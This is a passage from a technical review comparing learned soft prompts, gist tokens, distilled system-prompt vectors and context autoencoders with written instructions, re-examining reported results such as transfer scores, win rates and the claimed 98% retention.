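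However, the soft prompts were trained on far more data than GPT-3 was given. Each soft prompt was trained on a task's full training set, which ranged from 250 to 101,000 examples by Vu and colleagues' count, while GPT-3 was given only the few examples that fitted into its prompt. Lester and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint from each training run using the same development data on which they report scores, which favours the trained vectors a little. The result is good evidence that a soft prompt can use thousands of labelled examples, but it does not show that vectors work better than words when both are based on the same information.

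The models differed as well. Lester and colleagues tried to remove this difference by giving GPT-3's written prompts to T5, but T5 scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. In Li and Liang's preliminary tests, GPT-2 and BART failed to follow written task instructions, and only GPT-3 succeeded. Most models of that time therefore had hardly any working written prompts to compare with the learned vectors. Developers now train models specifically to follow instructions, so the early comparisons probably understate how well written prompts work today.

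A program can also use labelled examples to search for a good text prompt, which would make the comparison fairer. AutoPrompt (2020) does this by trying combinations of trigger words. Lester and colleagues note that it beats handwritten prompts but remains behind fine-tuning. Li and Liang argue that no such search can beat their input-layer vectors, since every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt.

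This is true of the best possible vectors of a given length, but gradient descent may not find them. In Li and Liang's experiment, 20 input-layer vectors scored 61.9 on E2E and 10 scored 62.2, although the best 20 vectors should do at least about as well as the best 10. The argument also applies only to how well the prompt fits the training examples. A text prompt that fits them less closely might do better on new inputs, because it has less room to overfit.

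In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) compared soft prompts with written instructions on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions. They used several hundred tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection in which every task comes with a written instruction, and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each task on 450 examples. On new inputs, the soft prompts averaged about 0.72 on ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1, while the written instructions scored about 0.2.

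Again, only the vectors benefited from the examples, since the model received the instructions without any. ROUGE-L probably widens the gap further, because it compares wording. If the correct output is "B" and the model writes "The answer is B", the correct answer scores only 0.4 because three of its four words don't match. Training on 450 examples teaches a soft prompt the exact form of the expected output, which many instructions don't specify. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from better answers and how much from better formatting. A fairer comparison would use a text prompt that includes some of the 450 examples, or one that a search program has fitted to them.

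Unlike soft prompts, written instructions can be used with models that accept only text from outside users. In the same study, scores went up when Kongsomjit and colleagues gave the written instructions to one such model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

### Using a soft prompt for another task

Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* that training a soft prompt takes much longer than fine-tuning, which gives developers a reason to reuse prompts they already have. A person can adapt the written instruction "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative" to laptop reviews by replacing one word. But nobody knows which numbers in a soft prompt stand for "film", if any do, so the simplest option is to try the whole prompt unchanged on laptop reviews.

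Su and colleagues trained a prompt on each of 17 tasks and tested it on the others. The tasks were of six types, including sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used T5-XXL and RoBERTa-Large, a model with 330 million weights that fills in missing words. RoBERTa-Large could handle only the 13 tasks with short, fixed answers. Prompts generally worked on other tasks of the same type. Some did better than the prompt trained on the task itself, usually when they came from a larger dataset. On tasks of a different type, most prompts did about as well as random vectors, though in T5-XXL some prompts for question answering and summarization also worked to some extent on sentiment analysis.

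Within a type of task, a soft prompt can transfer better than a fine-tuned model. Lester and colleagues trained both on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested them on other question sets, scoring answers by their overlap with the correct ones. On questions from school textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and the fine-tuned model 54.3. On another set drawn from Wikipedia, the fine-tuned model scored 68.9 and the soft prompt 67.1. They attribute the soft prompt's better transfer to its having less capacity to memorize quirks of the training data.

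Su and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which prompts transfer. They compared the prompts as vectors and by which neurons they activated in the model's upper layers. Neuron overlap was a slightly better predictor. Its rank correlation with transfer performance was 0.50 in RoBERTa-Large and 0.37 in T5-XXL, compared with 0.45 and 0.34 for the best measure of vector similarity. Neither measure is reliable enough to replace testing whether a prompt transfers.

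SPoT, a method from Vu and colleagues, trains a prompt on one or more source tasks and then continues training it on the new task. With T5-Base, they report that starting from a prompt trained on GLUE, an older set of eight tasks, raised the SuperGLUE score by 10.1 points, from 63.1 to 73.2. Part of this gain comes from longer training, because they trained their prompts for 262,144 steps on each task and the baseline for 30,000. When both had the longer training, the gain was 6.6 points.

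SPoT matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning at every size of T5, so prompt tuning does not need a model of 11 billion weights to be competitive. But ordinary fine-tuning did not have SPoT's additional GLUE data. When Vu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-XXL on GLUE first, SPoT was still ahead by 1.1 points.

They then tested 160 pairs of tasks on T5-Base, combining 16 large source tasks with 10 small target tasks. The average score without transfer was 74.7. Choosing the best of 48 source prompts for each target raised it to 80.7, but finding the best one meant training from all 48. To save this work, they trained a prompt briefly on the new task and looked for the most similar stored prompt. Starting from that prompt gave 76.7, and trying the 15 most similar gave 80.0. But similarity was clearly related to the benefit for only four of the ten target tasks. Starting from a prompt for natural language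 inference removed 19% of the errors on a set of yes-or-no questions, even though the two tasks' vectors were not very similar.

The old prompt makes training more successful, but in all of these SPoT experiments the developer still needs labelled examples of the new task. The target prompts for the 160 pairs were each trained for another 100,000 steps.

### Moving a soft prompt to another model

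A soft prompt trained for one model cannot be used directly in another, because each model has its own embeddings, often with a different number of entries. Embeddings have 1,024 entries in RoBERTa-Large and 4,096 in T5-XXL.

Su and colleagues tried to translate soft prompts from RoBERTa-Large to T5-XXL with a projector, a small neural network that takes all the vectors of one prompt and outputs vectors of the right size for the other model. In one of two training methods, they minimized the distance between the projector's output and the real T5 prompt for the same task. This worked for the task used in training, but on other tasks the results were no better than chance. That is not surprising, since a network trained on prompts for only one task can succeed by memorizing the T5 prompt for that task.

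In the other, they fed the projected prompt to T5-XXL and trained the projector to improve the model's performance on the task. The table shows T5-XXL's accuracy, in percent, on two sentiment tasks (IMDB and SST-2) and two inference tasks (MNLI and SNLI).

| Soft prompt in T5-XXL | IMDB | SST-2 | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on T5-XXL itself | 96.5 | 97.4 | 90.5 | 93.4 |
| Random vectors | 49.7 | 49.0 | 31.8 | 31.9 |
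| From RoBERTa, projector trained on laptop reviews | 82.9 | 89.3 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| From RoBERTa, projector trained on MNLI | 49.7 | 48.8 | 89.8 | 88.2 |

The projector trained on laptop reviews translated prompts for IMDB and SST-2 fairly well, although its training included no prompts for either, so some information about sentiment tasks carries over. It was useless for natural language inference, and the projector trained on MNLI was useless for sentiment. Neither projector is therefore a general translator between the two models, which would have to work for tasks of any type.

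Translated prompts can also serve as starting points for training on T5-XXL. Training on SNLI reached the usual result 30 times faster when it started from the MNLI projector's translation of the SNLI prompt. But training on SST-2 was also 18 times faster with that projector, even though its SST-2 prompt had scored at chance, so much of the speed-up must come from something other than knowledge of the task. The projector's output may be in a range of values that suits T5-XXL better than random numbers do.

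Written prompts can be used on another model without a projector, but they don't always keep their effect there either. Lester and colleagues found this when they tried GPT-3's prompts on T5. Unlike with learned vectors, any model can at least process the text, and a person can read it and adjust it when it works badly.

### Adding soft prompts together

People combine written instructions by putting one after the other. Someone who wants a review classifier to reply in Spanish adds "Answer in Spanish", and the original instruction stays as it was. Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, tested whether soft prompts can be combined by arithmetic. They record how far training moved a soft prompt from its starting values, and call this difference a task prompt vector. For two tasks *a* and *b*, they then add both differences to one starting point:

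$$\tau_a = P_a - P_{\text{start}}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{start}} + \lambda\,(\tau_a + \tau_b)$$

The factor λ lies between 0.1 and 1 and is chosen by testing ten values on labelled examples. The sum has as many vectors as each original prompt, so it takes up no more of the model's input than one of them does.

For prompts from different sources to be compatible, the differences that training makes to their vectors should work from any starting point. Belanec and colleagues tested this by adding the difference from one training run to the random starting values of another. In T5-Base, most tasks lost little, but the score on TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, fell from 95.5 to 26.5. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-7B, two newer and larger models, scores did not change significantly on any of 13 tasks. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because if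 training moves the vectors much further than the distance between two random starting points, exchanging those points would hardly affect the result.

The test of addition used only T5-Base and covered all 55 pairs of 11 classification tasks. Most tasks with two possible answers kept their performance when combined with another such task. Other combinations kept only one of the two skills, especially when the tasks had little in common. Belanec and colleagues highlight the pairs in which both tasks kept more than half of their original score, but guessing can be enough to meet this threshold. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives about 50%, which is more than half of an original score of 93%.

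They also tested the combined prompt on each task's inputs separately. A good result means that one soft prompt can do either task, presumably because the form of the input indicates which one is needed. These experiments did not test whether a combined prompt can make a single answer meet two requirements, as when "Answer in Spanish" is added to a classification instruction.

The sums were more useful as starting points for new tasks. With no further training, the sum of two inference prompts scored 71.5 on SciTail, a third inference task, slightly more than the 70.4 of the best SPoT prompt. On two tasks that sort texts by topic, the sum of two topic prompts scored zero, as did every SPoT prompt, probably because the new tasks had different topic names, which none of the prompts had taught the model to produce. A written instruction could have listed those names. After training on 100 examples,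 the sum reached 83.0 on one topic task and 61.1 on the other.

### Vectors trained to be combined

Two task prompts that are added together have never occurred together in training. Words appear in many combinations in training data, which is probably one reason a model can understand a new phrase made of familiar words. In *Learning to Compose Soft Prompts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, Nayak, Yu and Bach (2022) trained learned vectors in combination too. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of young tiger" and choosing the best match.

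Nayak and colleagues replaced the embedding of each adjective and noun with a trainable vector, starting from the word's own embedding. The vector for "young" was the same in "young tiger" and "young cat", so training had to find values that worked with several nouns. One of their datasets, MIT-States, has 115 adjectives and 245 nouns, which make 28,175 possible pairs, and training covered 1,262 of them. They then combined the vectors in new pairs.

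On a dataset of shoes, CLIP with the recombined vectors chose correctly among 18 new adjective-noun pairs 66.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% for ordinary CLIP. A conventional soft prompt, which replaced "a photo of" with learned vectors and left the adjectives and nouns unchanged, reached 49.3%. The recombined vectors also worked in longer phrases than those in training. On images labelled with two adjectives and a noun, such as "old white cat", Nayak and colleagues measured 72.6% accuracy with the vectors and 62.7% with ordinary CLIP.

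The gains were much smaller on the other datasets. On new pairs in MIT-States, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.9%. On C-GQA, the largest dataset, it rose from 25.0% to 26.8%, no better than the conventional soft prompt. The vectors were also less independent than words. They improved CLIP's recognition of adjectives alone but often worsened its recognition of nouns alone. Later work stopped using the same learned prompt for every image, and *Visual Adaptive Prompting for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) adjusts the vectors to each image.

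## Experiments that replace a written instruction with vectors

Other experiments start from a written text instead of labelled examples, and look for vectors that have the same effect on the model.

Most of these experiments use some form of context distillation. A model answers questions with a text *t* in its input, and a copy without the text learns to give the same answers with the same probabilities:

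$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid t, x)\,\big\|\,q(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* an answer, *p* the model with the text and *q* the copy without it. The model with the text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label any. Mu and colleagues trace the term "context distillation" to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022), who changed the copy's weights. Some researchers still do this. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains system prompts for medical and safety tasks into a model's weights, and reports higher accuracy than the older method of training the copy on the prompted model's answers. Other researchers keep the weights fixed and train vectors instead.

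### Distilling one text into a soft prompt

Wingate and colleagues kept the weights of GPT-2 fixed and trained only a soft prompt *P*:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x \mid t)\,\big\|\,p(x \mid P)\big)\Big]$$

In this version, *x* is a passage from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and usually has nothing to do with *t*. The soft prompt has to make the model assign each passage the same probability as it would with *t* in the prompt. Training took 75,000 steps, or one to four hours on a GPU, and had to be repeated for every new text.

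The experiments used soft prompts of up to 64 vectors on four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. The divergence fell steadily as the number of vectors grew, and it was about the same in all four models. In the prompt tuning experiments, by contrast, larger models needed fewer vectors, though the T5 models used there were up to seven times as large as the biggest GPT-2.

Wingate and colleagues tested what the vectors lose by compressing a paragraph about Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris who love to travel, and having GPT-2 answer questions about it. Accuracy fell as the number of vectors decreased, but it fell less on questions about travel, which comes up throughout the paragraph, than on questions about details mentioned once, such as the continent the couple have not visited. The evidence is thin because it comes from one paragraph and three general questions.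 For one of the three, GPT-2 had to complete "They love", which a model could do from the topic alone.

They also asked GPT-2 to repeat the paragraph and measured how probable each of its words was. A score of 0 meant the word was as probable as with no paragraph in the input, and 1 meant it was as probable as with the full paragraph. With 64 vectors, phrases such as "Frank and Cindy", "bakers" and "city of Paris, France" scored high. With one vector, few words besides "Frank", "of" and "France" did.

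The training objective probably explains part of this loss. A text about travel makes travel words a little more likely in many passages, so a vector that encodes the topic reduces the divergence on all of those passages. The fact that Frank and Cindy have not been to Africa changes the model's predictions only when a passage touches on that subject, which random passages hardly ever do.

For some purposes the loss does no harm. Wingate and colleagues used compressed texts to make GPT-2 less offensive. They wrote one context full of toxic sentences, about 900 tokens long, and another full of kind ones. For each candidate next token *w*, they compared its probability after the two contexts:

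$$s(w) = \frac{p(w \mid \text{kind context})}{p(w \mid \text{kind context}) + p(w \mid \text{toxic context})}$$

They then multiplied the model's ordinary probability for *w* by a power of this score. On 2,000 test prompts, the compressed contexts reduced toxicity about as well as the full texts or better, and a single vector often did best. Wingate and colleagues suggest that such a vector keeps only what the toxic sentences have in common. The vector replaces 900 tokens, but the method needs it to preserve only one property of them.

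Combining compressed texts worked less well. One context consisted of sentences about cats, and another primed the model for negative opinions. With only the cat sentences as text, GPT-2 mentioned cats in 60% of its completions of "I thought the movie was", and adding the negative text reduced this to 50%. When each context was compressed into 32 vectors, adding the negative context reduced the share from 69% to 23%. The combined vectors produced negative opinions somewhat more often (76%) than the combined text did (65%).

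### One model that compresses any instruction

Gist tokens remove the need to train again for every text. Suppose the instruction is "Translate this to French" and the input is "The cat". Mu and colleagues place one or more copies of a new token, the gist token, between the two. The gist tokens can attend to the instruction, but a modified attention mask, which determines which tokens can attend to which, stops the input and the answer from doing so. The instruction can therefore influence the answer only through the gist tokens' keys and values.

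The rest is ordinary instruction tuning, in which a model trains on many instructions paired with good answers. If the gist token lacks something the answer depends on, the loss goes up, and gradient descent changes the model's weights so that the token includes it. The new mask takes about ten lines of code and adds no compute to the tuning.

T5 needs two more restrictions because its encoder processes text in both directions. The instruction and the gist token must not attend to the input, or the compressed instruction would depend on that input. The decoder, which writes the answer, must not attend to the instruction.

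The method works on new instructions because training optimizes a way of compressing and not one compressed result. Mu and colleagues express this by averaging the distillation loss over a whole distribution of instructions $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T},\,x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid t, x)\,\big\|\,p_G(y \mid G(t), x)\big)\Big]$$

*G(t)* stands for the keys and values that the language model itself computes on the gist token after reading *t*. The model already has to interpret an instruction to follow it, so training mainly has to teach it to store the result on the gist token. Mu and colleagues approximated this divergence by training on answers that two versions of GPT-3 had written.

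### How closely gist tokens matched the instructions

The training data, Alpaca+, contains 130,321 examples with 104,664 different instructions. Mu and colleagues held back three test sets: 1,000 instructions from the training data with new inputs, 1,000 new instructions from the same source, and 252 instructions written by people. The last set is the hardest. Its instructions are longer (about 26 tokens on average, against 20 in training) and differ more from the training data.

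"Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens" compared the gist models with two controls. The positive control had the same training and the same extra token, but an ordinary attention mask, so it could use the full instruction. The negative control never received the instruction. ChatGPT judged pairs of answers that were not labeled by model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won against the positive control. Ties count as half a win, so 50 means equal quality.

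| Model | What it received | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | One gist token | 48.6 | 49.7 | 45.8 |
| | One keyword fragment | 34.5 | 29.3 | 24.6 |
| | No instruction | 31.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | One gist token | 50.8 | 46.2 | 42.5 |
| | One keyword fragment | 35.9 | 31.0 | 28.4 |
| | No instruction | 29.7 | 25.6 | 29.6 |

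A model without any instruction still wins 22% to 32% of the time, partly because the input often suggests the task. Relative to that baseline, one gist token preserved 85% of the benefit of the human-written instructions in LLaMA and 63% in FLAN-T5. Human raters judged 100 of these cases and gave the gist answers a win rate of 52.3% for LLaMA (confidence interval 46% to 58%) and 40.6% for FLAN-T5 (35% to 47%). They therefore found no loss in LLaMA and a clear loss in FLAN-T5. Additional gist tokens hardly helped, and using ten made LLaMA worse in some tests.

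The gist models did less well on a stricter test, which was whether they produced exactly the same answer as the positive control. They matched it nearly half the time on familiar instructions, 20% to 25% of the time on new ones, and about 10% of the time on those written by people. Compression does not account for all of these differences, because the gist model and its control were trained separately and an open question has many good answers. But a win rate only measures whether a judge finds one answer as good as another, and a judge may like an answer that ignores part of the instruction. For example, when asked for the top cities in France and the best aspects of each, FLAN-T5 with a gist token wrote only about Paris. ChatGPT preferred this answer because it was more detailed, but all three human raters chose the control's list of cities.

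The gist models had particular trouble reproducing exact wording. When an instruction listed the categories for a news headline, including "Arts & Culture", FLAN-T5's gist version answered "Culture". LLaMA got this one right, but its gist version sometimes failed to stop. Asked to write an example table of contents, it repeated the same heading for hundreds of tokens. Mu and colleagues do not know why only the gist models did this. They warn that compression loses some of an instruction's nuance and advise developers to test carefully before deployment. Gist tokens save storage but hardly any time compared with ordinary caching.

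### Comparisons with shorter text

Mu and colleagues reduced each instruction to a single text token to match the gist tokens' compression ratio of 26. They used a statistical formula to find the most distinctive word and kept that word's first token. "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" became "salary", and the instruction about news categories became "bu". LLaMA responded to "bu" and the headline with "No such bias detected." This baseline shows that one token of text is too little, but the experiment did not test the short instructions a person might write, such as "Ask boss for a raise", which is only about five tokens.

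*Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* (Jung and Kim, 2023) tests a better text baseline on the same test sets. Jung and Kim trained a small network to choose which prompt tokens to delete. The network received a reward equal to the fraction deleted if the language model's answer stayed similar enough to its answer to the full prompt, and a penalty otherwise. On GPT2-XL, the network removed 22% to 24% of the tokens, and the shortened prompts won 47% to 49% of comparisons with the originals. On FLAN-T5-XL, it removed 25% to 28%, with win rates of 42% to 45%. These win rates are close to those for gist tokens, but the compression ratio is only about 1.3. The comparison is indirect because Jung and Kim used different models and shortened the input along with the instruction.

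Deleting tokens is also a poor way to shorten text. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026) tests prompts that use worked examples to classify business conversations. As the number of examples grew, methods that rewrite them as task instructions maintained or improved their accuracy. Two other methods shorten the text by half by deleting tokens. Selective Context's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 62.1% as examples were added, and LLMLingua-2's stayed below 50%. Baselines that only delete tokens therefore understate how accurate a short text prompt can be.

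Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of short, well-written instructions in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They chose 15 requirements that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, using 50 to 70 words or writing in lowercase. For each requirement, they trained one input-layer vector on a frozen model by distillation, so that placing the vector after a question would have the same effect as the written instruction. They switched among ten wordings of each instruction during training ("Answer in Spanish", "Reply in Spanish") so that the vector would not reflect the quirks of one sentence. They report that a vector is as effective as the instruction for single requirements. Since these instructions are only a few tokens long, the vectors save almost no space.

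Belanec and colleagues tested sums of soft prompts but left open whether combined vectors can make one answer meet two requirements. Radevski and colleagues found that they can, but that placing the vectors next to each other is not enough. They also trained an "and" vector, which goes between the others, on pairs of requirements. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met all requirements, for combinations the "and" vector was not trained on.

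| What the model received | Two requirements | Three requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Vectors side by side | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Vectors joined by the word "and" | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Vectors joined by the trained "and" vector | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Trained vectors and written instructions together | 76.3 | 62.9 |

With three requirements, the vectors did better than written instructions in only three of the seven models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. They did about the same in the smaller Llama model and slightly worse in the larger Llama, OLMo-7B and Gemma3-4B. In all seven models, the order of the three requirements affected the results more when they were given as vectors than as written instructions. Combining vectors with written instructions always worked better than using the instructions alone. In the larger Llama model, for example, the combination met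 all three requirements 52.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the instructions.

Each vector was trained on thousands of questions, while the instructions had no training, so a small advantage for the vectors is not surprising. The experiment suggests that vectors can't easily beat a plain sentence when the instruction is short.

### One vector for a long system prompt

Replacing a longer text saves more tokens. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) replace a whole system prompt with one vector at the input layer, which they call a Behavior-Equivalent Token. The model stays frozen, and each prompt needs its own vector.

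The method starts with a helper vector *a* that tells the model to repeat the text before it. Dong and colleagues train it once for each model, on about a gigabyte of varied text. They then train the replacement vector *b* for a system prompt *t* with two losses. The reconstruction loss requires the model to reproduce the prompt when it receives *b* followed by *a*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\sum_{j} \log p\big(t_j \mid b,\, a,\, t_{<j}\big)$$

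The distillation loss concerns behaviour. The model with the full prompt answers a user's question *q*, and the vector has to lead to the same probabilities at each of the *n* tokens of that answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(\cdot \mid t, q, y_{<i})\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot \mid b, q, y_{<i})\Big)$$

Dong and colleagues soften both distributions with a temperature of 2, which gives improbable tokens more influence. They describe reconstruction and distillation as successive stages, but their algorithm minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, $0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$. After training, they discard *a* and place *b* before the user's question. They found that 100 to 180 questions without labelled answers were enough.

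The two main tests are RoleLLM and GSM8K. In RoleLLM, the model plays one of 95 characters. The system prompt, about 337 tokens long, describes the character and adds rules, such as not revealing that the speaker is an AI. GPT-4o compares the model's answers with reference answers by an older version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and its prompt of about 1,584 tokens is mostly worked examples.

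### What the reported 98% measures

Dong and colleagues report that one vector retains about 98% of the full prompt's performance. They calculate this by dividing the score with the vector by the score with the prompt. This ratio can be high even without the vector, because a model can answer questions without a system prompt. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B scores 42.01 with no prompt and 43.57 with the full prompt, a ratio of 96%.

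A better measure is how much of the prompt's effect survives, which means subtracting the score without a prompt from both numbers:

$$\text{share of effect} = \frac{S_{\text{vector}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on RoleLLM, this measure gives (66.17 − 60.37) / (69.29 − 60.37) = 65%, while the simple ratio is 95%. The table shows both measures for all eight results.

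| Model | Test | No prompt | Full prompt | One vector | Simple ratio | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | RoleLLM | 17.67 | 47.56 | 46.71 | 98% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 42.01 | 43.57 | 42.97 | 99% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RoleLLM | 41.77 | 65.42 | 66.51 | 102% | 105% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 70.19 | 74.32 | 74.37 | 100% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RoleLLM | 60.37 | 69.29 | 66.17 | 95% | 65% |
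| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 73.67 | 81.98 | 81.71 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | RoleLLM | 38.75 | 94.50 | 92.87 | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 69.97 | 82.42 | 83.15 | 101% | 106% |

For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, Dong and colleagues print 99.12%, apparently because they divided the full-prompt score by the vector's score.

By this stricter measure, the vector still preserves about 97% of the effect or more in six of the eight cases. The strongest case is Qwen3-4B on RoleLLM, where the prompt raises the score by 56 points and the vector recovers 54 of them. The 62% for Llama-3.2-1B means little, because the prompt itself adds only 1.6 points. The 65% for Llama-3.1-8B is stronger evidence of a real loss, and the share fell to 58% when Dong and colleagues repeated the RoleLLM evaluation with a Qwen model as the judge.

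RoleLLM win rates also measure more than staying in character. Llama-3.1-8B wins 60% of its comparisons when its input does not describe the character, so GPT-4o's judgments must also depend on other qualities, perhaps fluency or helpfulness. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the vector preserves hidden rules, such as not revealing that the speaker is an AI, but the win rate does not measure how often the model obeys each rule.

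### Repeating a prompt and obeying it

Dong and colleagues also tested a vector trained only to make the model reproduce the system prompt, a method from earlier work on rebuilding texts. With this vector, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.4 on RoleLLM and 2.5 on GSM8K, compared with 60.4 and 73.7 with no prompt. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 0.08 on RoleLLM and sometimes repeated phrases such as "your response to your response". Only Qwen3-4B on RoleLLM did better with the vector (52.2) than without a prompt (38.8).

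Dong and colleagues argue that this vector combines the prompt's content with a command to recite it, and that the command interferes when a user asks a question. They introduced the helper vector *a* to separate the two. But when they trained *b* using *a* and the reconstruction loss alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.5 and 2.5, no better than before. The model could repeat the text when told to, but it did not follow the text as an instruction.

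Reconstruction did help when combined with distillation. Averaged over the four models, distillation alone scored 53.6 on RoleLLM and 66.9 on GSM8K, and adding reconstruction with the helper vector raised these scores to 68.1 and 70.6. A hundred or so questions can show only part of what a system prompt does, so the reconstruction loss may supply content that those questions miss. The helper vector also made training more reliable. Five runs for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K scored between 42.7 and 43.1 with it, but scores ranged from 7 to 41 with distillation and reconstruction alone.

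Ordinary soft prompts, trained on the datasets' labelled answers, mostly did worse than the Behavior-Equivalent Token. Several did worse than no prompt, including all those for Llama-3.1-8B on RoleLLM. Soft prompts that do worse than no prompt were probably poorly trained, so these results are weak evidence of how well soft prompts can do on these tasks.

### How long the replaced prompts were

The claim that one vector can replace 3,000 tokens comes from a different test, in which the model continues dialogues from the Harry Potter novels. Each worked example adds about 750 tokens to the prompt, so four add about 3,000. Dong and colleagues measured perplexity (*e* raised to the average cross-entropy loss), which is lower when the model predicts the real dialogue better. With two examples, perplexity was 26.1 for the uncompressed prompt and 20.3 for the vector that replaced it. Compressing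 four examples into one vector gave 18.2, and compressing six gave 20.2.

The vector predicts the dialogue better than the prompt does, which should not happen if it only imitated the prompt. It probably also learned something else from training on many dialogues, such as their usual style or format. This makes the vector more useful but less faithful to the original instruction.

The longest prompts in these tests were long because of their examples. The longest one that mainly gives instructions is the RoleLLM prompt, at 337 tokens. Examples of one task repeat much of the same information, whereas a deployed system prompt of similar length may contain dozens of separate rules, each relevant only to certain questions. If rare details are lost first, as Wingate and colleagues found with GPT-2, a long list of rules would be a harder test than a long list of examples.

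Dong and colleagues estimate that the savings from using a vector make up for its training after about 481 uses. The time before the first word of an answer fell by 10% to 23% on RoleLLM and by 28% to 59% on GSM8K. These comparisons are with processing the full prompt for every request, so a developer who already caches the prompt would save much less, as with gist tokens.

### Behaviour that began without an instruction

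The experiments so far started with a written instruction and trained vectors to imitate it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They started with a model that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics, which they call the expert. They trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on the expert's correct answers to make the model's earlier version behave like the expert, then asked whether a written instruction could do the same.

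Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the KL divergence between the earlier model and the expert each method removed. The soft prompt removed 86.8%. It made the model more likely to write "But" and "Check" after an intermediate result and less likely to write "So" and "Thus", as if the model had learned to check its work. They therefore wrote an instruction that told the model to question and check each result before moving on, which removed 2.1%. A longer version, which also asked for a second method and for edge cases, removed 1.6%, and a neutral request to read the problem carefully removed 1.1%.

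Zhang and colleagues conclude that the soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words", but their evidence shows only that two short instructions to check results did not reproduce its effect. They did not search for better wordings or put any of the expert's solutions in the prompt as examples. The divergence also counts every habit of phrasing, such as how often the expert begins a sentence with "But", which an instruction to check results does not specify. The comparison does not include the accuracy of the answers, so the instructions may have improved the mathematics without making the model sound like the expert.

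## Experiments that compress whole documents into vectors

A system prompt describes how a model should behave, and much of it matters for nearly every answer. A document mostly contains facts, only a few of which are needed to answer any one question. Developers usually want to compress the document before anyone has asked a question, so the vectors have to keep facts that may never be needed.

### How a context autoencoder works

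The In-context Autoencoder (ICAE) of Ge and colleagues uses Llama as both encoder and decoder. The decoder is the original model, frozen, and the encoder is a copy with LoRA matrices added, which increase its size by about 1%. To compress a 512-token passage, the encoder processes the passage followed by 128 memory tokens, which have learned embeddings. The memory tokens attend to the passage in every layer, and their vectors after the last layer are called memory slots. The decoder receives these slots at its input layer in place of the passage's word embeddings, followed by the user's question.

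The encoder first trains on ordinary text from the Pile, with two objectives. For reconstruction, the decoder receives the slots and a special marker *a*, and has to repeat the passage *c*. For continuation, it receives only the slots and has to predict *o*, the text that came next. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log p(c \mid m_1, \ldots, m_k, a)\; -\; (1-\lambda) \log p(o \mid m_1, \ldots, m_k),$$

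where $m_1, \ldots, m_k$ are the slots. Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. As in prompt tuning, the gradients pass backwards through the frozen decoder. Here they change the encoder, which can then compress a new passage without further training.

A second round of training teaches the encoder to support answers to questions. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions and answers about 20,000 passages, which gave 240,000 training examples. One example pairs a news article about the Partnership on AI with a question about which five companies set it up. Many later systems also pair a compressor with a decoder and train for both reconstruction and continuation, as *When Less is More* (2026) describes.

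### Copying a passage and answering questions about it

From 128 slots, ICAE can rebuild a 512-token passage almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 99.3 out of 100. Many of its errors are harmless paraphrases. In a sentence from a paper's abstract, it changed "The results prove" to "The experimental evidence proves". But the sentence compared two ways of learning, and the rebuilt version also made the meaningless claim that one of them "behaves like us to the same extent".

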